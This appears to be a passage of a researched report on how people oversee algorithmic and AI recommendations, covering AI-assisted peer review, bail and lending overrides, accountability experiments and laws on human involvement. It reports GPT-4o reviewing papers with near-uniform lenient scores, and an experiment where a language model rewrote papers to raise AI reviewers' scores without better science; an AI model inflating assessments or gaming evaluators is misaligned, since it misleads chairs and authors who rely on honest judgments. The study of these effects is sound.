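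Suppose four reviewers score a borderline paper and one score is a point too high, which raises the mean by 0.25. If each extra point of mean score raises the paper's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, the inflated score raises that chance by 5 percentage points. The 20-point figure is an assumption for illustration, and the real figure varies between conferences.

People can limit the effect of an AI's error at two stages of this process. A reviewer can ignore a chatbot's overly generous verdict and keep the extra point out of the score the chair sees. If the extra point does reach the chair, the chair can discount the review. But the chair can also make the error worse, for example by being more persuaded by a fluent review than by its score alone.

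### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They subtracted its false-alarm rate, which they estimated from reviews written before ChatGPT existed, and concluded that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. GPTZero flagged at least one review for about half of the papers.

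On average, AI-assisted reviews had scores 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review had the higher one in an estimated 53.4% of pairs. Differences between papers can't explain this gap, since each comparison is within the same paper, but differences between reviewers could. Reviewers who use a chatbot may be more generous anyway, perhaps because they have less time to justify a harsh score.

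To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers took nearly 2,600 papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and matched each to a paper on a similar topic with only human reviews. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The table breaks this difference down by the average of the scores the two papers shared. The acceptance rates were calculated from the study's regression results.

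| Average of the shared scores | Acceptance rate with only human reviews | Effect of an AI-assisted review in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 21% | −1.4 (6.9) |
| 2 to 3 | 16% | +3.0 (2.9) |
| 3 to 4 | 16% | +4.3 (2.3) |
| 4 to 5 | 26% | +1.1 (2.1) |
| 5 to 6 | 74% | +4.9 (2.2) |
| 6 to 7 | 97% | −1.5 (7.1) |

Russo Latona and colleagues emphasise the 4.9-point estimate for papers with shared scores between 5 and 6, which they describe as borderline. A peer-reviewed version by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), also titled *The AI Review Lottery*, reports the same figure. But the estimate is only 1.1 points for papers between 4 and 5, which were also close to the acceptance threshold. It is nearly as large for papers between 3 and 4, which were much less likely to be accepted, as for those between 5 and 6. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the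 study gives little reason to think the effect is concentrated near the threshold.

The effect is also larger than the scores alone would explain. Acceptance rises by about 48 percentage points between the 4-to-5 and 5-to-6 groups, much more than the 20 assumed above. Even at that rate, an extra 0.14 points on one of four reviews would raise the mean score by 0.035 and the chance of acceptance by under 2 percentage points. Perhaps chairs found the text of AI-assisted reviews persuasive, or the matched papers differed in some way the researchers could not see. The gap could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.5 to 9 percentage points.

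The result is sensitive to differences the matching missed. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, it could lose statistical significance if such a difference gave one paper in each pair a 52% chance, instead of 50%, of being the one with the AI-assisted review. A difference that small is plausible. For example, some topics may attract both busier reviewers and more sympathetic chairs.

The acceptance rates at the top of the table are also hard to believe. A score of 1 means "strong reject", yet the regressions imply that ICLR accepted about a fifth of the human-reviewed papers whose shared scores averaged below 2. This may be due to a problem in the data, and it needs an explanation before anyone relies on the 4.9 points.

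### Leniency towards weak papers

More recent work shows that weaker papers benefit most from the higher scores. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied ICLR 2024 and 2025, using word frequencies to detect AI-written text. By their measure, almost 27% of the 2025 reviews contained a substantial amount of it. They set aside one human review of each paper as a rough guide to its quality and compared the other reviews. When the set-aside review gave a 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers.

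This leniency applied to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers benefited more from it because they were overrepresented among the weak submissions. AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, but other papers only 0.25 points higher. This 0.38-point difference initially looked like favouritism, but it shrank to about 0.10 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper.

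Extra generosity to weak papers should change relatively few decisions. Adding half a point to one of four reviews raises the mean score by about 0.12, which is seldom enough to get a paper accepted when every reviewer dislikes it. But a paper with one score of 3 may have better scores from its other reviewers, and then the extra half point could change the decision.

A chatbot working alone was far more lenient than human reviewers who used AI. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. It scored papers written without AI 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, while reviewers who used AI scored such papers only 0.24 points higher than reviewers who did not.

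Dividing 0.24 by 1.6 gives 15%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much of the chatbot's leniency reviewers passed on. Many of them may have decided on a score themselves and used AI only to improve their prose, in which case they had no AI score to resist. Others may have used a different model or asked it to be critical.

### Chairs who used AI

Area chairs also use AI, and about 49% of their reports for ICLR 2025 contained a substantial amount of AI-written text by Sharma and colleagues' measure. Across 2024 and 2025, among papers in the same research area with similar reviewer scores, those with an AI-assisted report had about 1.24 times the odds of acceptance of those without one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. In the same regression, a similar increase is associated with one of four reviewers giving a score a quarter of a point higher.

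The estimate is less precise than Sharma and colleagues report. Their confidence interval corresponds to odds between 1.23 and 1.25 times as high, but a regression on about 19,000 papers could not produce an interval that narrow. The narrowest possible interval would run from about 1.17 to 1.31.

Chairs do not seem to have simply copied a chatbot's decision. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a decision, it accepted 19% of them, while the conference accepted 47%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI mainly to write up acceptances, which require little more than a summary, and write the more detailed rejections themselves. In that case the chairs would have decided before using AI, so it would not have influenced their decisions. It is also possible that lenient chairs are more likely to use AI.

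### Why predicting a decision is not influencing it

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used data from ICLR 2026, where a detector had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, they tested how well average human and AI scores predicted the final decision. Human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and AI scores 0.710, using the same ranking measure as for the two admissions models earlier. This means that human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores.

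ICLR 2026 had nearly four reviews per paper, so most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones. The human scores could therefore predict decisions better even if chairs gave every review equal weight, so the result doesn't show that chairs recognised the AI reviews and discounted them.

Suppose a chair averages three human scores and one AI score. The four scores vary equally from paper to paper, and any two have a correlation of 0.3. The average of the human scores then has a correlation of 0.94 with the chair's average, while the AI score has a correlation of only 0.69. The chair gives all four scores equal weight, but the human average predicts the result much better because it includes three of the four scores.

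Even with equal numbers of reviews, a score can match a decision without influencing it, as the bail trial in Dane County showed. If AI reviews are worse at telling strong papers from weak ones, they will predict decisions less well even when chairs ignore every score.

The same objection applies to a comparison by Sharma and colleagues. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, 77.7% of human reviews agreed with the conference's final decision, compared with 73.8% of AI-assisted ones. The researchers take this as a sign that human reviews had more influence, but human reviewers may have judged the papers more as the chairs did. To measure influence, a conference would have to hide randomly chosen reviews from chairs and see whether the chairs' decisions changed.

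### When reviewers make the same mistake

Authors benefit from having several reviewers because the reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) model this with an editor who averages reviewers' estimates of a paper's quality. They propose that journals run their own AI review before human review and let authors respond to it. They also warn that reviewers who see the same AI report may anchor on it and make the same mistakes.

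The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose each reviewer's score has an error with a standard deviation of one point. If four reviewers' errors are uncorrelated, the error of their average score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 0.79 points, which is worse than the 0.71 points for two reviewers with uncorrelated errors.

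Reviewers who privately use similar chatbots could create this problem without the editor knowing. When Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the systems' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The weak correlation with human scores suggests that the systems share preferences that human experts do not. Agreement among the systems would not show this by itself, because good judges also tend to agree with each other.

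Authors can exploit those preferences. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without improving the science. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. If one of a paper's four reviews came from an AI reviewer, the rewrite would raise the paper's mean score by 0.11 points and, at the assumed slope, its chance of acceptance by about 2 percentage points. A human reviewer who copied the AI's score would pass the full increase on to the chair.

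### An AI review without a score

A conference that provides its own AI reviews can omit scores from them so that they don't affect a paper's average. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did this for its 2026 conference, whose review process ran from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained a summary, strengths and weaknesses, but no rating or recommendation.

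Such a review can still affect the decision if it persuades a reviewer to change a score or a chair to take an objection seriously. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, authors could reply to the AI review as they would to a human one, and people made all the decisions. AAAI also planned to later give senior committee members an AI summary of the reviews and discussion. A summary has no score either, but what it omits can influence a decision, as with the recruiters' interview summaries.

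Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. About 54% of those who answered about AI reviews found them useful, and 20% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in spotting technical errors. But they thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues, and in written comments they often complained that the reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and importance. This pattern would make AI reviews more useful for identifying things to check than for deciding whether to accept a paper.

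Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said that it did not. This is weak evidence of buffering because people chose whether to answer, and only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs. People may also be wrong about what influenced them. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor tended to follow them.

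If the 13.8% figure is accurate, it could still mean many changed opinions at a conference this large. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether those changes affected which papers were accepted. Giving every paper an official AI review does benefit authors by removing a source of luck. At ICLR 2024, whether a paper got an AI-assisted review depended on its reviewers' habits. AAAI's reviewers could still use chatbots privately, however.

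### AI feedback for reviewers

ICLR 2025 kept AI further from the decision and tested its effect in a randomised trial. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, which ran in October and November 2024. The system commented on reviewers' own reviews. It prompted them to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out parts of the paper they might have missed and flagged unprofessional remarks. It had no access to their scores and did not suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could read its comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

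In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2. The reviewer still wanted more evidence and changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Revisions added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though the reviewers in these cases had adopted most of the suggestions.

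Scores changed much less than the text. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the papers with none, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

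Thakkar and colleagues conclude that the feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. Based on the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The interval just includes the 3.1 points that Russo Latona and colleagues attributed to having an AI-assisted review. An increase in acceptances would not necessarily be a mistake, because authors may be better able to answer clearer criticism.

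The reviewers' accounts help explain why their words changed more than their scores. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of and interviews with reviewers who had used the system at ICLR 2025. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to judge the paper.

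## How blame and accountability shape overrides

The reviewers at ICLR could ignore the AI's comments without giving a reason, but a judge or loan officer who departs from a score often leaves a record and may have to answer for the decision if it turns out badly. That can lead people to follow a score they believe is wrong.

Suppose a mistaken override costs a reader three units of blame and a mistaken acceptance of the score costs one. Let p be the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the score is wrong. Overriding is a mistake if the score is right, so its expected blame is 3(1 − p). Accepting is a mistake if the score is wrong, so its expected blame is p. A reader who wants as little blame as possible overrides only when

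3(1 − p) < p, or p > 3/4.

A reader should override a score when the probability that it is wrong exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the harm from a mistaken override and b is the harm from mistakenly accepting the score. If the two harms are equal, this threshold is 50%, so a reader who is 60% or 70% sure that the score is wrong should override it, even though following it will avoid blame.

The reader also needs much stronger evidence to override. If 30 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the reader overrides only after finding a fact that is more than seven times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances drew equal blame, a fact more than 2.3 times as likely would be enough.

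An office can create this imbalance without meaning to discourage overrides. Suppose managers look into every bad outcome that follows an override but only a third of those that follow an accepted score. Even if they treat every mistake they find alike, the expected blame for a bad outcome is three times as high after an override.

Blame can also depend on the direction of the override. An admissions officer who admits someone with a low score may have to explain the student's failing grades two years later. If the officer rejects someone with a high score, nobody is likely to find out how well that person would have done. An officer who fears blame might therefore overrule high scores freely but rarely overrule low ones.

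### Bail judges with a recommendation to point to

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses Kentucky's bail reform to separate the effect of blame from the effect of information. Before the reform, court staff already told judges by phone whether a checklist rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

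Decisions not to require money nevertheless rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had not considered the risk level before, because the law also made discussing it a compulsory part of the phone call. Albright estimated that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious.

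Albright's explanation is that judges risked less blame for a lenient decision that went wrong when they could point to the recommendation. The public can see when a released defendant commits a new offence, but cannot see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Suppose money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge considers misconduct after a lenient decision five times as bad as a detention. A 50% chance of detention is then as bad as a 10% chance of misconduct, so the judge requires money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If pointing to a recommendation halves the blame for misconduct, the cut-off rises to 20%.

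Anecdotes support this. Albright cites judges in New York who routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures.

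But the Kentucky data cannot show that fear of blame was the reason. Judges may have treated the recommendation as the legislature's instruction, or changed their own view of what was reasonable. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability, and refers more broadly, in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, to a change in the cost of certain decisions.

Judges also kept much of their independence. Before the reform, they released 32% of defendants without money bail, so a 50% rise implies that they still required money from roughly half of the people the law recommended releasing without it. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

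### Who feels responsible

A reader may also stop feeling responsible for the outcome, which psychologists call displacement of responsibility. This is different from calculating that someone else will take the blame. Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *It’s not my responsibility*, link this displacement to working with algorithms that restrict people's autonomy, and report that such work also facilitates unethical behaviour.

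Overseers who feel less responsible when software restricts how they can intervene may not hold the AI or its developer more responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw an AI system with the help of such software. The restriction did not change how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be. When oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, the paper recommends giving overseers the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires.

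Green warns that front-line workers will be blamed, which seems to contradict Albright's idea that a recommendation protects them from blame. Both could be right about different decisions, because a worker who follows the software can share the blame with its designers, while one who overrides it bears the blame alone.

### When accountability makes people check

The obvious remedy is to hold people accountable for following a bad score as well. Long before current AI tools existed, psychologists tested whether this reduces automation bias, mostly in flight simulators.

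People can follow a machine even when they know how to catch its mistakes. In *Automation*, Skitka had students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

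The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. This general distrust did not protect them. The aid improved their overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

People who feel accountable for how they use automation seem to use it better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that students and pilots who felt accountable in this way checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But that feeling is hard to create. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. The pilots who did better were those who reported feeling accountable, whether or not accountability had been imposed on them, and careful pilots may be more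 likely both to feel accountable and to check.

Other experiments give more reason to think that imposed accountability helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable. The sample was small for comparing two levels of reliability with and without accountability.

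*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports an experiment in which 40 participants played a game with an automated partner. Half were told to expect an interview about how they had played. This group shared resources differently from the others but did not rate themselves significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. A rule requiring people to explain their decisions may therefore change their behaviour without producing the feeling of accountability that distinguished the better pilots.

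Accountability can also lead people to agree with their boss. According to Wilkins's summary, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. People who do know those views can avoid criticism by adopting them, without thinking any harder. Hall (2015) notes that the same review found that accountability weakens some biases and strengthens others. If the head of an office has spent a year praising a new model, the staff know which view to adopt, and asking them to justify their decisions may only make them follow the score more.

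### Written reasons and a supervisor's signature

Many institutions ask for a written reason only when someone departs from the score. This rewards agreement, because agreeing lets the reader finish the file sooner. Suppose wrongly overriding the score and wrongly following it each bring one unit of blame, and writing a reason is as unpleasant as 0.2 units. The reader then overrides only when the score is more than 60% likely to be wrong, instead of 50%. If the office requires a reason for every decision, the effort is the same either way and the threshold returns to 50%.

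If each reason takes three minutes to write, explaining 100 overrides among 1,000 decisions takes five hours, and explaining all 1,000 decisions takes fifty. An office could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of all decisions, which would take five hours without making it easier to agree with the score than to override it. Readers would have to decide before they knew which files the office had picked, because otherwise they could choose whichever decision was easier to explain on those files. However, a random tenth would include only about ten of the 100 overrides, which is too few for an office that wants to learn what its readers know that the model doesn't take into account.

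Kentucky's experience suggests that a very light requirement to give a reason does not stop judges from overriding. But a reason as brief as "flight risk" is nearly useless to anyone who later wants to know why the judge disagreed. The trade-credit experiment provides better evidence that paperwork affects overrides, since suppliers departed more from the recommended limit when a slider made departures easier to document. Neither study compares requiring reasons only for overrides with requiring reasons for every decision.

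Requiring a supervisor's approval makes an override more trouble, but it also means that someone else has agreed to it. Suppose that, for the reader with the three-to-one blame, a signature halves the blame for a mistaken override to 1.5 units. That alone would lower the threshold for overriding from 75% to 60%. But if asking for the signature is as unpleasant as half a unit of blame, the threshold rises to 80%, and the reader follows more scores they doubt than they did without the rule. Whether the rule encourages good overrides may therefore depend on how approachable the supervisor is.

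Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed approval to dismiss flagged calls. They still caught errors, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight automation bias, which suggests that the rule may have made workers a little too willing to investigate. Workers did not need the same approval to investigate unflagged calls. This one-sided rule makes sense if leaving a child in danger is worse than investigating unnecessarily, but it will not balance the two kinds of mistake.

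### Deciding before the score appears

A reader can avoid anchoring on a score by recording a judgement before seeing it. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested a version of this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. Each credit committee consisted of the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two other specialists. A committee that could not agree could refer the case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, but both options were expensive for the bank.

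The researchers randomly assigned applications in eight branches to three groups over four months, starting in late 2010. The committee never saw a credit score for the first group and had the score from the beginning for the second. For the third, it made an interim decision knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then revise that decision. The score used only information already in the file.

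Committees without a score reached a decision on 89% of applications. Having a score raised this by 4.6 percentage points, which cut undecided cases by about two-fifths. Committees with a score also spent 16% longer on each application, with most of the increase on the harder ones, so they were not using the score as an excuse to stop thinking.

Most of the increase in decisions came before committees saw the score. In the group that first made an interim decision without it, the share of applications decided rose by 3.9 percentage points at the interim stage and 5.2 points by the end, and committees almost never revised an interim decision. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting a score gave members a reason to use what they already knew. For example, a member who wanted to approve a friend's loan would soon have to defend that choice against a number everyone could see, while an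 honest member could use the number to justify a difficult decision.

The early increase may also have occurred because the interim decision was not binding, since people may be readier to commit when they can still back out. They hardly ever did back out, which counts against this explanation, but a committee may also stick to its first answer out of stubbornness. A control group that made a non-binding decision with no score to follow would have settled the matter.

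If an admissions office asked readers for a judgement before showing them the score, it would reward independent reading and have the record needed to measure how much the score changes their judgements. Entering two judgements per file takes some time, although at BancaMia the extra time compared with showing the score at once was not statistically significant. A more serious drawback is that readers may cling to their first judgement when the score contains useful information.

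The first judgement may also become less independent over time. By the third month of the trial, committees were reaching decisions on applications without scores about as often as on the others. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees had learned to infer the score from the file. A reader who can do that and expects criticism for disagreeing with the score may write down a guess at it instead of an honest opinion. Offices should therefore avoid treating a gap between the first judgement and the score as a mistake.

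### Committees

A committee spreads the blame for an override, so its members may be more willing to override a score than one person alone. They may also each leave the work to someone else, or pass the decision on. BancaMia paid the same bonus whether the committee or a regional manager approved a loan, and committees without scores left 11% of applications undecided. Each application took three or four people 4.7 minutes, or 14 to 19 minutes of staff time in total.

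Members can also conform to the most senior person in the room, who at BancaMia was the loan officer's immediate superior. Paravisini and Schoar note in an earlier draft, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (2013), that greater transparency can in theory harm performance if people want to match their superior's opinion. That does not seem to have happened in the trial. The pilot branches had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches elsewhere, so committees probably did not give up valuable soft information to match the score. But every application in the trial went to a committee, so the study cannot show whether committees handle scores better than individuals do.

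The voting rule can matter as much as the discussion. Suppose two people check each rejection that a model recommends, and each would independently overrule half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. If either person can overrule the model alone, as at the "la Caixa" Foundation, they overturn 75% of the wrong rejections and 36% of the right ones. If both have to agree, those figures fall to 25% and 4%. The first rule suits the foundation, which worries most about losing a good project, but a lender that loses money on every bad loan might reasonably choose the second.

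### Auditing both kinds of decision

An office that reviews only its overrides will catch mistaken overrides but not mistaken decisions to follow the score, so its readers will learn that following the score is safe. If the office also audits decisions that followed the score, accepting a bad score becomes as risky for readers as making a bad override. Laboratory experiments support this, since people held accountable for accuracy made fewer automation errors, although the tasks in those experiments had known answers.

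Overrides and acceptances carry the same risk of an audit only if the office audits them at the same rate. Suppose readers make 100 overrides and 900 acceptances, and the office audits 50 of each. An override then has a 50% chance of being audited, and an acceptance less than 6%. Auditing a tenth of each would equalise the risk but leave only ten overrides to learn from. The office could audit a tenth of all decisions for staff appraisals and read additional overrides purely for research, provided that staff believe the research won't affect their appraisals.

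Auditors should not assume that more overrides are better. Honest auditors would have told most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied to override less. Auditors also should not treat the score as the right answer, because readers could then please them by following it. They can avoid this by reading the file and recording their own decision before seeing the score.

Auditing a holistic decision takes considerable time, since a useful audit means rereading the whole file. The auditor's disagreement with a reader is also only another opinion in fields like admissions, where no outcome can settle who was right. But an auditor can still find that a reader missed a page of the file or gave a reason that the file contradicts.

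### Discretion in less visible places

These rules all apply when someone accepts or overrides a score, and staff who dislike them can exercise discretion elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite ethnographic research by Brayne and Christin in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Professionals there resisted algorithmic tools, and where the tools took hold, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation rather than disappear.

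A loan officer could avoid the need for an override by changing what goes into the score. BancaMia's model used officers' own impressions of how well organised a business was and how well the applicant understood it. An officer who wanted to help an applicant could raise those ratings a little, and the committee would see a good score. Paravisini and Schoar's earlier draft cites evidence by Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) that loan officers elsewhere may game scoring models like this. At BancaMia, scores predicted default about as well during the trial as at other times, so there was no sign of widespread manipulation, at least over four months.

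Strict rules on overrides make it more tempting to inflate an applicant's ratings instead, because a generous rating needs no signature or written reason. An institution can look for this by comparing how many applicants score just above and just below a cut-off. If far more score just above it, somebody may be adjusting the inputs. The institution can also have a second person rate a sample of applicants without knowing which ratings would get them over the cut-off.

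## What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws exempt an organisation from certain duties to applicants if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision, which gives the organisation a reason to claim that one is. The claim is easy to make if the legal test is only whether somebody was present, and harder if it also covers whether that person had authority to disagree, understood the score or had any real influence on the result.

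### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expected human reviewers to check automated recommendations and not apply them routinely, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This is stricter than a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which seems to require only that a human be present for a process to fall outside the article. The ICO's older guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, has similar wording,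 requiring that no human be involved in the process. Read literally, it would exclude a process from Article 22 even if an employee clicked "confirm" on every recommendation, a result the regulator did not accept.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that if producing the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell the applicant how it had reached the score, and the lender would not know.

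The evidence of strong reliance was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted from the judgment in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). This is an agreement rate, and it has the weakness that the Wisconsin bail trial exposed. A bank that ignored the score but refused everyone with heavy debts might turn away nearly the same people. The Court did not have to examine this possibility, because it took the facts from the German court that referred the case.

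The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes, so the article protects applicants who never object. But the judgment was about the agency that made the score, and the Court did not say how carefully a bank employee has to read a file.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as most automated scores of applicants do.

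The Act also loosened the restrictions on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation may now make most significant decisions this way, although tighter limits apply if it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. As of May 2026, the EU had not loosened its restrictions on automated recruitment, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

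The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an official who approved every decision unread would still count as human involvement.

The regulator's draft guidance for everyone else, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), covers all four points for automated decision-making (ADM). Reviewers should have the authority to change a decision, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and step in while they can still affect the result. They have to do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

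This is still the regulator's proposed reading, and the courts may read the Act differently. The consultation closed in May 2026, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

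The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is that, under this reading, many employers are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding cannot show how common the problem is.

Most of these employers thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to review the answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager concentrates on candidates marked green and glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has the candidates' answers and makes the final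 click. A manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in some applications but not others.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) instead regulates the system that the person oversees. It classes most AI used to select students, screen job applicants or assess consumers' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

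These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law. The date for admissions, hiring and credit is now 2 December 2027. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported the amending law's entry into force.

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A supplier could satisfy much of it with clear explanations and an easy way to override the system, even if users rarely did so. The article does not explicitly require evidence that oversight corrects mistakes, so it addresses only part of Green's objection to oversight policies.

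Influence matters more in Article 6, which exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a supplier of applicant scores could rarely use it.

### California and New York City

California's privacy rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A covered business must notify people and explain its use of the technology on request. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when it offers an appeal to a person who can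 overturn the decision.

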